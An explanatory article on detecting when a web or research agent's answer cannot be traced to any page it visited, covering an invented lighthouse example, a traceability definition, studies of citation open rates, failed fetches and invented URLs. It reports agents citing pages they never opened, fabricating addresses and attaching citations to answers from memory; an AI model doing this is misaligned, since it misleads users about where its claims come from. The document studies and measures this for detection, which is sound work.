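# Detecting when an AI agent's answer cannot be traced to any page it visited

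## What does it mean for an answer to be traceable to a page?

A web agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that searches, opens and operates web pages over many steps to complete a task. Some web agents return a one-line answer. Research agents, which vendors sell as "deep research", return a long report with citations. In both cases, the content can come from pages the agent came across during the task or from what the model learned in training, and the wording rarely shows which. Readers usually assume that a confident statement with a link came from the linked page, but sometimes the statement doesn't appear on any page the agent opened.

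Detecting such cases requires comparing the answer with a record of what the agent received. An example will introduce the terms needed for this comparison.

### An example run

Suppose a user asks when the Skerrin Point lighthouse got electric light, how tall its tower is and who designed it. (The lighthouse and everything about it are invented.) The agent works as follows:

1. It searches for the history of the lighthouse. The search engine returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a line or two of text.
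2. It opens a page by the local history society, which dates the switch to electricity to 1934.
3. It searches for the height of the tower. In the new list, the entry for a tourist board's page includes the words "31-metre tower". The agent does not open that page.
4. It opens a page by the harbour authority, which dates the first lighting to 1871 and contains nothing about the tower's height or designer.
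5. It answers: "The lighthouse got electric light in 1934, 63 years after its first lighting. The tower is 31 metres tall. Tobias Renn designed it." It cites the history society for the first sentence, the tourist board for the second and the harbour authority for the third.

The full sequence from question to answer is a *run*, which many papers call a "trajectory". *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) models each step of a run as a triple: the model's reasoning, the action it took, and what came back. What came back is the *observation*, which can be a list of search results, the text of a page or a screenshot. The lighthouse run has four observations: two result lists and two page texts.

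A *snippet* is the short extract of a page shown in search results. An agent can read a snippet without opening the page, as happened here with the tower's height. An *opened page* is one that the agent fetched or navigated to during the run. Some fetches return no content, so an agent can open a page without reading it. A *claim* is one statement in the answer that a reader can check separately. The lighthouse answer contains four: the year, the interval of 63 years, the height and the designer.

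### The formal test

Write *o*₁ to *o*ₙ for the observations in a run, and split the answer into claims *s*₁ to *s*ₘ. A text *supports* a claim if a reader of that text would accept the claim as stated or implied by it. Then:

> A claim *s* is **traceable** in a run if some set *P* of one or more observations from that run supports *s*. If *P* contains several observations, whoever judges the claim has to name them.

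The traceability of a whole answer is the share of its *m* claims that pass. In the example, three of the four claims pass. The history society's page (*o*₂) supports the year. No page contains the number 63, but it follows by subtraction from *o*₂ and *o*₄ together. A snippet in the second result list (*o*₃) supports the height. No set of observations supports the designer's name. The model produced it from what it learned in training, which makes it an *answer from memory*.

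A checker must name the combination of observations that supports a claim because long runs can return hundreds of observations. If the checker could appeal to all of them at once, almost any plausible claim would seem to have support.

A claim is traceable if the text the agent received during the run includes a passage that supports it. This holds even if the agent cited the wrong page or none, and whether or not the passage led the model to make the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record and analyse agent runs, treats support as a property of the claim and the passage alone. A passage can therefore support a claim even if no agent ever retrieved it, and citing a passage does not make it support the claim. Wang and colleagues also point out that "support" needs a threshold, which the people running a check must fix in advance.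 Otherwise a second group of checkers will not reproduce their results.

### Where the idea comes from

The test adapts a standard that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) named "Attributable to Identified Sources" in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Earlier studies of made-up content in summaries and dialogue had each used their own terms and annotator instructions. The Google researchers replaced these with a question that any competent speaker can answer. Given a sentence *s* and some source passages *P*, would a generic hearer affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*"?

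A sentence has to make sense alone before it can be traced to a page. "He was 25 years old" doesn't say who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" is still incomplete because it was true for only one year of his life. A sentence giving Harrison's age when the album *Wonderwall Music* was released is complete. A paragraph with his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports that sentence, even if it doesn't state his age. When a sentence depends on earlier conversation, the procedure is to work out a standalone paraphrase and judge that instead. Current methods that split an answer into separately checkable claims face the same problem.

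Some inferences are less clear-cut. One example in the paper gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, with the claim that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues expected annotators to differ on such cases and had five people judge each example. They told annotators not to count an output as fully attributable if it left out important context or changed even slight details. They deliberately did not ask whether the output was true, and left the quality of the source to other measures.

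Unlike traceability, their definition takes *P* to be whatever the system provides with its sentence. A web agent can cite one address after taking the fact from another page, so a test for agents has to search every page visited during the run.

Browsing and collecting evidence along the way also dates from 2021, when Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser in *WebGPT*. The model could send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, look for a phrase on the page, or quote. The quote command worked only if the quoted text was on the current page, and the system stored the extract with the page's title and domain name. Once browsing ended, the model received the question and the stored quotes and composed its answer. Every reference therefore came from a page that the model had open when it saved the quote.

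This design was meant to help the human raters whose judgements trained the model. Deciding whether an arbitrary claim is true can be technical and subjective. It is easier to decide whether a handful of quotes supports the claim, and raters agree with each other more often when they do. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of training rewards the model for picking quotes that raters will find convincing, even if those quotes are a one-sided selection. The model also sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. When asked a trick question about whether dreaming and wishing bring success, it answered that thought alone can make a wish come true.

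*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) measured the gap between support and truth. Human raters judged the best answers of its system, GopherCite, to be both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the system showed no improvement in truthfulness. A document about a fictional world, for example, can support a claim that is actually false. WebGPT beat plain GPT-3 on the same test, but its developers credited this to a preference for reliable sources, which came from Bing's filtering and their own instructions. Checking whether a page supports an answer does not measure how reliable the page is.

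### Five questions that are easy to confuse

When people ask whether an answer "has a source", they may mean any of these:

1. Does the cited address exist?
2. Did the agent open it?
3. Does its text support the claim?
4. Did the agent rely on it?
5. Is the claim true?

The lighthouse run shows how the answers can differ. In this invented example, 1934 is right, Renn was the designer, and 31 metres is wrong because the tourist board mistook the lamp's height above the sea for the height of the tower. The second and last rows of the table are variations on the original run.

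| Claim and cited page | Exists? | Opened? | Supports? | Relied on? | True? | Traceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light in 1934; history society | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| The same, but the model had the year from training and wanted only a link | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | **yes** |
| Tower of 31 metres; tourist board | yes | no | yes | snippet only | no | **yes** |
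| Designed by Tobias Renn; harbour authority | yes | yes | no | no | yes | **no** |
| Automatic since 1988; an address the model made up | no | no | no | no | no | **no** |

The claim about the height is traceable but false, so a checker who looks only at truth will reject it. The same checker will accept the claim about the designer, which is correct but untraceable. A checker who looks only at traceability will accept the first claim and reject the second.

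The same separations appear in *MagTrace* (2026), which compared ways of having a language model report the magnetic order of materials with citations to the scientific literature. When the model worked without search, none of the cited titles led to a real paper for 25% of the magnetic orders whose citations could be looked up. Checking that cited papers exist catches these cases, but it misses real papers that contradict the claim. Of the 122 citations that led to a paper with an abstract, 21 (17%) had an abstract that contradicted the claim. Such contradictions fell to 65 of 1,274 citations (5%) with a single search and 36 of 550 (7%) with the full agent.

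An agent can also cite a real page without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures for the step from citation to support. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. Provenance soundness is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim, above a set threshold. The two are separate because a citation can lead to a real paper that does not support the specific relationship asserted. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish links the agent declares from links that a human or a model has judged to hold. A declared link that fails this judgement is a citation error, such as the citation of the harbour authority's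 page for Renn. A link that holds but that the agent never declared is an attribution gap. The 63-year figure has such a gap, because the agent cited only the history society, although one of the two numbers in the subtraction comes from the harbour authority's page.

Reliance is harder to detect, because a model can produce an answer first and then attach a source that fits it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that up to 57% of citations lacked this reliance on the cited document.

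The five questions also require different evidence. A web request shows whether an address exists, and the browsing record shows whether the agent opened it. Deciding whether the page supports the answer requires reading the page's text and judging it against the answer. Finding out whether the agent relied on the page usually requires an experiment on the model, and checking whether the answer is true requires knowledge from outside the run.

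### Why a correct but untraceable answer matters

Renn did design the lighthouse, but the user does not know that, and the linked page does not name a designer. To check the sentence, the user has to start the research again. Rasheed and colleagues argue that the main burden for a careful reader of an agent's report is tracing claims to their sources, more than reading the report. They call an agent auditable only if an independent reviewer can use the output, the recorded links and the cited sources to verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The Renn sentence fails that standard even though it is true.

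Rasheed and colleagues argue that sources will still matter even if better models make fewer mistakes, because being right and showing where something came from are different abilities. Someone who receives a synthesis of dozens of papers still needs to know which paper supports which claim. This argument is convincing for claims on which a decision depends, but weaker for common knowledge, where few readers want a link. However, a correct answer from memory and an invented one look the same, including the citation, so finding one such sentence to be right gives the user little reason to trust the next.

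Untraceable answers also distort the tests developers use to compare agents. Most of these tests score the final answer against a key, but a correct answer is no evidence that an agent can browse if the model could have produced it without browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this on BrowseComp, a widely used set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts. With tools, it got 73%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and just under 70% with them. A ranking by final score puts MiniMax slightly ahead, although tools added 28.5 points to its score and 49.4 to DeepSeek's.

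Questions about recent events remove most of this head start. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before it was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort on both sets, so the drop is probably not due to harder questions. The pattern was similar on the 800 fresh English and Chinese questions in *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), where accuracy was below 11% without web tools and below 50% with them.

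A model that answers correctly without tools may have memorised the fact or guessed it from broad knowledge, and with four attempts it may simply have been lucky. The distinction doesn't matter for a test of searching, because no page supplied the answer in any of these cases.

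## When has an agent really read a page?

A traceability check looks for a claim's support in the text and images that reached the model during the run. The browsing record often holds less, and may contain only a list of addresses, which can include pages whose content never reached the model.

### Degrees of contact with a page

| Contact | What reached the model | What a checker can conclude |
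|---|---|---|
| The address appeared in a result list | The address and usually a title | The agent could have opened the page |
| The model read the snippet | A line or two that the search engine chose | Claims that those lines support are traceable |
| The agent fetched the page | Anything from the full text to an error message | The agent sent a request, but content may not have arrived |
| A tool cut the text to fit | The beginning of the page, or passages that a program selected | Claims that the remaining text supports are traceable |
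| The agent took a screenshot | The part of the page inside the browser window | Claims that a reader could confirm from the image are traceable |

A snippet is sometimes enough for an answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's latest revenue. With its own web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its attempts. The snippets contained the current value for 90% of the finance facts but only 8% of the changes to US drug labels. For sports, they contained the player's current club in 72% of cases and the old one in 70%, so they often contained both.

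In one prompt, dated 8 August 2026, Luna had to say whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, with a link to an outdated article on paypal.com.

Across seven model configurations given the same search results, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited an opened page. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap, because the least accurate model also opened the fewest pages. Reading the page still seems to matter. Google's Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to search, and none when Walters and colleagues put the page into the prompt.

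A log that marks pages only as "retrieved" doesn't show whether the agent opened them. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 adopted a wrong answer from a misleading hint in ten runs. It had retrieved the page with the right answer in eight of them but opened it in only three.

For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up two websites, planted unguessable codes in the pages and asked commercial AI services to report them. A correct code could only have come from the part of the page where it was planted. xAI's service downloaded pages of one and two megabytes in full but reported only the codes in the first half megabyte. OpenAI's service downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files and then rejected them as unsupported. None of the services from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic returned text that a page adds by running JavaScript. The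 websites' logs showed ordinary downloads in all these cases. Conversely, the services sometimes answered from a copy they had fetched for another customer, which left no new visit in the logs.

Most of a downloaded page may not reach the model. In the search pipeline measured in *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026), software processed a median of 761 kilobytes of HTML per query and gave the model 7.1 kilobytes of selected text. The text the model receives also depends on the tool. In *UniACE* (2026), a live fetch of a Wikipedia article returned about 13,000 characters, beginning with menus, while the offline version of the test supplied short prepared extracts.

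Agents that work from screenshots see only what fits in the window. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), the window measured 1,280 by 1,200 pixels, and each scroll moved it by 600. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) placed a subscription offer exactly one window below the visible part of a page, and no agent found it. With an added instruction to look for discount codes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the offer in eight of ten runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash in one and GPT-4o in none. Newer models may scroll further, but the log must still contain those scrolls. Content outside the window may still be on the page, as *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) points out, so an agent's failure to see something doesn't prove that the page lacked it.

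The page's code cannot replace the screenshot. Some sites in *WebFovea* (2026) disguise digits by putting obscure characters in the code and using a custom font to display them as numbers. On one site this affected only 3.5% of a line, but that part was the value the agent needed. A checker who searched the code for the number would not find it, although the model could read it in the screenshot. Charts and maps can also keep values in labels that appear only when the pointer rests on them.

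### Fetches that succeed without returning the page

A web server answers each request with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. A 200 doesn't prove that the intended page arrived, though many programs treat it as proof. In the lighthouse example, the harbour authority's server could have returned a captcha with status 200, and a list of the addresses the agent requested would look the same as if the server had returned the page.

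*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens by requesting 10,307 addresses over three days in October 2026. The addresses included pages from sites of varying popularity, links that sites list for language models, and random addresses that did not exist. Another 4,795 came from ExpertQA, a dataset of cited answers that experts had checked. A static client sent one plain request to each address. For most addresses, a rendered client also loaded the page in a real browser, ran its scripts and saved the visible text. A language model then sorted the responses into seven types. The counts below cover the 4,560 static responses with status 200, including those from random addresses.

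| Outcome | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The article, product or listing itself | 3,575 |
| Block | "Location not supported" | 83 |
| Challenge | A captcha or a check for bots | 159 |
| Shell | Menus and a footer around a product list that never loads | 354 |
| Error or substitute | A "not found" message, or the homepage in place of the article | 341 |
| Parked | A placeholder on an unused domain | 27 |
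| Consent wall | A privacy notice in front of the article | 21 |

All types except content count as unusable. Zhang also compared the two clients' versions of each page to catch incomplete content. The measure, *r*, averages the share of the rendered page's sentences that appear in the static text and the share of its numerical facts that do. If both versions contain content but *r* is below 0.5, the static version counts as unusable.

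Of the 7,293 real pages, 60.2% returned status 200 to the static client, and the automatic labels marked 20.9% of those responses as unusable. The unusable share was 9.8% for links that sites list for language models, 23.2% for the sources cited in ExpertQA and 26.3% for the most popular sites.

These automatic labels mark too many pages as unusable. Claude, another language model, reviewed 300 responses from a held-out part of the data without seeing the labels. Based on that review, an estimated 20.0% of pages there were unusable (95% interval 13% to 28%), compared with 25.5% according to the labels. If the labels overcount to the same degree elsewhere, the overall share is closer to 16% than to 20.9%. A human then labelled 60 of the reviewed pages blind and agreed with Claude on 47 of the 57 that could be decided. All ten disagreements were resolved in Claude's favour, but Claude took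 part in the discussion, so the 82% agreement beforehand is the better guide.

Of the sites that answered requests for the random addresses, 13.1% returned status 200 for a page that did not exist, which web engineers call a "soft 404". Some of these responses were homepages or listings that read like normal content. A checker can recognise such a substitute only by comparing it with the page the agent requested.

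Simple rules catch most unusable responses. The best combination flagged a page if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if it redirected from a deeper address to the homepage, or if its wording resembled the site's reply to a random address. In the reviewed sample, these rules caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. They caught 79% when Zhang left out the random addresses, which the rules detect easily. A trained text classifier caught 91% but wrongly flagged 13%. The language model Qwen3-32B, given only instructions, caught just 57% because it misclassified most shells as content.

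Opening every page in a real browser would fix many shells, but each page took a median of 19.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 for a static request. Using the browser only for flagged pages yielded about as much usable content as using it for every page. It also reduced the share of unusable responses that went unnoticed from 25.7% to 7.8%, according to the automatic labels. The need for a browser varies with the pages an agent visits. *Semantics Delivery Network* found that at least 39% of 500 addresses from search results lost over half their text without JavaScript, a much higher share than Zhang's counts suggest.

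Mistaking failed fetches for content also distorts studies of citations. For each ExpertQA claim, a language model judged whether the source's text from 2023 supported the claim and whether the page as it was in 2026 did. A source had silently drifted if the 2023 text supported the claim but the 2026 page returned status 200 and did not support it. Counting every status-200 response as the real page gave a drift rate of 21.9%. Excluding the unusable responses reduced it to 5.8%.

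Of the 274 apparent changes, 217 came from unusable responses. In 73 of those, the fetcher hit a block or a challenge, and the original page may have been intact. The true drift rate may be somewhat above 5.8%, because the labels also discard some usable pages. The simple rules, which let some unusable pages through, gave a rate of 10.2%.

### The same address with different content

On many sites, what a page displays depends on filters, menus or a search form. Some sites write these settings into the address, but others do not. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SGR-BENCH*, write *V*(*W*, *s*) for what website *W* displays in state *s*, where the state is the combination of filters, views and selections in force. The evidence for an answer does not appear in the default state *s*₀. The agent has to find a series of states *s*₁ to *s*ₖ that together display it:

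> *E*(*a*) ⊆ *V*(*W*, *s*₁) ∪ … ∪ *V*(*W*, *s*ₖ)

Here *E*(*a*) is the evidence for the answer *a*. A log that records only *W* leaves out which part of the site the agent saw.

The benchmark has 100 tasks based on 12 public data collections. One task covered the 585 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that matched the search "medical OR doctor". Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for "medical bills OR doctors" instead and got 2,311 complaints, so the rest of its analysis, including the peak months and leading states, was based on the wrong set. A judge who saw only the resulting data could confirm the agent's figures against it, but would also need the search terms to notice the mistake.

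Such errors were common. GPT-5.5, the best system, scored 66% on individual table entries but 43% on complete rows. Both are F1 scores, which penalise missing and surplus entries. Li and colleagues examined 156 failed runs and found that the agent used the wrong scope, such as the wrong region or period, in 37.2% of them. In another 27.6%, it used the wrong criterion, such as a different definition of a field. Mistakes in assembling the final answer accounted for only 10.3%. The agents in this audit could search, fetch pages and read PDFs but could not click through a site, so agents that operate a browser might do better.

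Logins cause the same difficulty, because two users can see different pages at one address, and a checker without the agent's account may get only a login form.

### Why fetching the page again is a poor substitute

A checker who has only the URLs can fetch the pages again. This shows whether the pages support the claim today, but their content may differ from what the model received.

A page may change between the agent's visit and a later check. *LongSearchEval* (2026), which revisits the addresses that agents cite, notes that pages can also redirect, disappear or start to block visitors. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) captured the cited pages at a different time from Google's summaries, so correct statements about the weather or school closures could look wrong. It excluded at least 25 summaries, containing 248 claims, for this reason.

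*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) measured such changes for online tools rather than web pages by repeating 246 recorded runs on live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the same result and 67% returned a different one without any error. Only 0.4% failed in a way that could be attributed to a changed interface or missing data. A different result can still contain the fact a checker needs, so support would be lost in fewer than 67% of cases.

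A checker who fetches a page immediately after the agent may still see a different version, because the agent may have received an old copy. Chen and colleagues asked AI services about 90 homepages that change often. Anthropic's service used a copy more than an hour old for 65% of its answers and more than a week old for 7%. The services also stored errors. After the researchers repaired a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for the rest of the test, up to about 11 hours. A checker who opened the repaired page might wrongly conclude that the agent had read it.

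The type of client matters as well. Of the pages that refused Zhang's static client, 43.5% returned status 200 to the browser.

Running the agent again does not solve the problem, because hosted models change and a repeat is a new experiment, as the documentation of the run recorder *NovaFabric* (2026) points out. *Rollout Cards* (2026) adds that once researchers discard their run records, anyone with a new question about the same behaviour has to generate new runs.

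### What the log has to keep

To make the traceability test possible, a log needs at least the following for each observation:

1. The final address after any redirects, with the filters, search terms and form entries if the address does not contain them.
2. The time of retrieval and, if the agent received a stored copy, the copy's age.
3. The outcome, such as content, challenge or shell. Zhang recommends that fetch tools return this with every response, because the status code does not show it.
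4. The exact text or image that the tool passed to the model, after all conversion and cutting.

Storing the original page instead of what the model received would take more space and could mislead a judge, who might find support in a passage the model never saw. The selected text is usually small, although screenshots take more room. The log also needs separate protection against later changes.

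Outsiders often cannot compile such a log for commercial services. Among the APIs that Chen and colleagues tested, only Anthropic's returned both the retrieval time and the exact text. Some products don't show their browsing steps at all.

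## Did the agent open the pages it cites?

With a browsing record, a checker can compare the addresses the answer cites with those the agent opened. This doesn't require reading any pages or using a judge, meaning a language model that decides whether a text supports a claim, so it takes the least work of any check on an agent's answer and is a sensible one to run first.

### Matching the two lists

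The check has five steps:

1. Extract every address the answer cites. A program can search the text for strings beginning with "http" or read the citation fields that some services return with the text.
2. Normalise these addresses and the ones in the log, so that different spellings of the same address match.
3. Look up each cited address among the pages the agent opened.
4. Look up the rest in everything else the agent received, such as search results and links on opened pages.
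5. Request any address that appears in none of these places, to find out whether it exists.

In the lighthouse run, step 3 finds the pages of the history society and the harbour authority. Step 4 finds the tourist board's page, which the agent knew only from a snippet. The made-up address for the claim "automatic since 1988" appears nowhere in the run. Unless the user supplied it, the model must have produced it, so links that appear nowhere in the run deserve the most suspicion.

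Without step 2, the check raises false alarms. The first three rows of this table use invented paths on the history society's site. The last row concerns arXiv, a large repository of research papers.

| In the log | In the answer | Why a literal comparison fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/lighthouse` | `/lighthouse/` | Final slash | Remove it from both |
| `/lighthouse` | `/lighthouse?utm_source=news` | Tracking parameter, which tells a site where a visitor came from | Remove known tracking parameters |
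| `/p/482` | `/lighthouse` | The first address redirects to the second | Log the final address too |
| An arXiv `/pdf/` address | The `/abs/` address of the same paper | Two addresses for one paper | Treat them as one |

Suppose a report cites 20 pages and the agent opened 12 of them. If 5 of those 12 cited URLs include a tracking parameter that the logged URLs don't, an exact text comparison finds 7 matches and gives an open rate of 35% instead of 60%.

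Removing too much of an address causes the opposite error, where a page counts as opened when it was not. If a site puts search terms after the question mark, a program that deletes that part would treat two different searches as the same page. Similarly, if a program merges arXiv addresses, an agent that opened only the `/abs/` page, which contains just the abstract, still counts as having opened the paper.

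Agents that cite by identifier avoid most of this. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives the agent an ID with every search result and page, and the agent attaches the IDs of the relevant snippets to each claim. The agent is also instructed to open only addresses that a search returned. A checker then only has to confirm that the cited ID occurs in the run. This check is still necessary because a model can invent IDs even when told not to.

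### How often agents open what they cite

Singha Roy and colleagues measured open rates for six systems that write research reports and tried to measure a seventh. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol used OpenAI's search tool, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 used Anthropic's search and fetch tools. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents, and Gemini Deep Research is Google's commercial one. The 125 questions came from four test sets and required synthesizing many documents. Before matching links, the researchers merged variants of the same arXiv link and removed tracking parameters and trailing slashes. They counted each cited link once per test set.

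The cells show opened links out of cited links. The last column combines the four sets.

| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 217 of 294 (73.8%) | 63 of 97 (64.9%) | 36 of 118 (30.5%) | 25 of 85 (29.4%) | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 169 of 611 (27.7%) | 88 of 293 (30.0%) | 68 of 422 (16.1%) | 70 of 248 (28.2%) | 25% |
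| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 of 496 (19.2%) | 34 of 256 (13.3%) | 27 of 291 (9.3%) | 17 of 190 (8.9%) | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 of 1,458 (2.3%) | 19 of 536 (3.5%) | 8 of 750 (1.1%) | 6 of 559 (1.1%) | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 1,277 (0.9%) | 13 of 561 (2.3%) | 10 of 751 (1.3%) | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | 1% |
| DR Tulu | 5 of 1,082 (0.5%) | 0 of 445 | 0 of 303 | 0 of 290 | 0.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | no record | no record | no record | no record | – |

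On ResearcherBench, 45 of Luna's 65 reports and 44 of Sonnet 5's cited no page that the model had opened. A citation is therefore not evidence that the agent read the page.

The figures depend on how a log records an opened page. OpenAI's tool lists the model's actions as searches, page openings or searches within a page, but it also returns opened pages inside the results of other calls. Singha Roy and colleagues so looked for a header that marks opened content. Counting only the listed actions would have missed about three quarters of the openings. If the same share were missed among Luna's cited links on ResearcherBench, its measured rate of opening them would have been about 5% instead of 19%.

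A report can be traceable even if the agent opened few of the pages it cites, because search snippets can contain the facts it reports. Luna's snippets had a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph, which is enough for a date or a test score. But the model did not receive the rest of an unopened page, including any qualifications, and Singha Roy and colleagues suspect that this contributes to overstated conclusions.

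A high open rate can also mislead, because an agent may open a page without receiving its full text. When QUEST visits a page, a second model, GPT-5-mini, reads it and returns selected evidence and a short summary, guided by a goal that QUEST has stated. QUEST never receives the raw page. DeepResearcher-7B, one of the agents in *PatchScout* (2026), also receives summaries from a separate reader model. For agents like these, a checker has to compare claims with what the reader model returned instead of the full page. Any logged visit may also have returned only a captcha or an error message.

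### What vendors leave out of the record

The rates for the two Claude models cover only pages they fetched in full. The models may have read much more than the table shows, because Anthropic's search tool also returns page content, encrypted so that customers cannot read it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool*, each result includes a readable address and title, the date of the site's last update and the encrypted content, which customers have to send back unchanged to continue the conversation.

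For each citation, the service also returns up to 150 characters of the cited text. In the documentation's sample response, Claude answers that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan. The readable excerpt contains Shannon's dates of birth and death, then breaks off in a list of professions. It supports the date, but an outsider cannot tell whether the encrypted part mentions Petoskey.

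In newer versions of the tool, Claude can write code that filters the search results, so that only part of them reaches the model. Anthropic includes the unfiltered results in the response by default, but customers can choose to leave them out. A log may then lack addresses that the search returned, and step 4 would wrongly class those addresses as unknown to the agent.

The evidence conflicts on whether Gemini Deep Research reveals which pages it visited. Singha Roy and colleagues received only the final report and its links, so they could not measure an open rate. *PatchScout*, which also used a preview of the service, extracted addresses the agent had visited. The setup may explain the difference. The sample programs in Google's documentation for the service, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, start a task in the background and print the text of its last step, and summaries of the model's thinking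 are optional. Even a complete list of visited addresses would allow only address matching.

### Addresses that never existed

Step 5 doesn't require a log, because anyone can request a cited address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They used answers that other researchers had collected for 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The systems are several generations old, so the rates describe 2025 systems better than current ones.

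The test first requests each address in a way that imitates a normal browser. An address counts as dead if the connection fails or the server returns any error except status code 403, which often means the site blocks bots. A program then searches for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past versions of web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed, so Rao and colleagues call the link "stale". If it has no copy, they call the address "hallucinated".

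| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
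| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Between 5% and 18% of the addresses were dead, and between 3% and 13% had apparently never existed. The second range could be too high or too low, although Rao and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. The method counts a real page as invented if the page has disappeared and the archive never saved it, and it misses invented addresses on sites that return status 200 for any request. The 13% upper end also excludes three other systems with rates of 100%. Rao and colleagues left them out because the pattern suggested that they had not searched the web at all.

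Google's research agent cited 113 addresses per question and OpenAI's cited 41, while the simpler search models cited 3 to 24. Of the two agents' addresses, 10.7% had apparently never existed, against 4.8% for the other eight systems. Google's agent accounts for nearly all of this gap, because it supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than that of most search models. The data therefore don't show that research agents in general invent more addresses.

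Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent working over many steps may blend parts of real addresses into plausible new ones. They also guess that OpenAI's agent had a lower rate because it could cite only pages it had visited. They could not test this without access to the system. Luna's open rates show that OpenAI's later search tool has no such restriction, but this is weak evidence about the 2025 agent, which is a different product.

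The archive had no copy of any dead address cited by four OpenAI search models, which would fit models that write addresses from memory. It had copies of 65% of the dead pages cited by OpenAI's research agent, as one would expect if a search engine had returned links to pages that later vanished. Address normalisation could also affect these figures. If a cited address contains a tracking parameter, the lookup can miss a copy archived under the plain address, so a page that has merely disappeared looks invented.

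For the study's second dataset, three somewhat newer models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered ExpertQA questions in 32 fields, yielding 168,021 addresses. Of these, 8.2% were dead, with rates by field ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's links on healthcare and medicine were dead 17.4% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence that models invented addresses, because the addresses came from the sources that each provider's search tool returned, and a search index can list pages that no longer exist.

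Sites that block bots leave much uncertainty. Reddit, which limits automated requests, accounted for 18% of GPT-5.1's links. Rao and colleagues counted all of these as live after spot checks, but counting them all as dead would raise that model's rate from 8.5% to 26.7%. They also used a real browser to open 383 pages that had returned a 403, and classed 99.7% as "not dead", but most of these showed only a block or a paywall. A publisher's site might respond to a made-up address in the same way, so this result does not prove that the cited articles exist.

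### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues also turned the test into urlhealth, an 83-line Python tool that a model can use while it writes. The tool labels an address as live if the server returns 200. If the server returns 404, it labels the address as dead when the archive has a copy and as probably hallucinated when it doesn't. It labels everything else as unknown.

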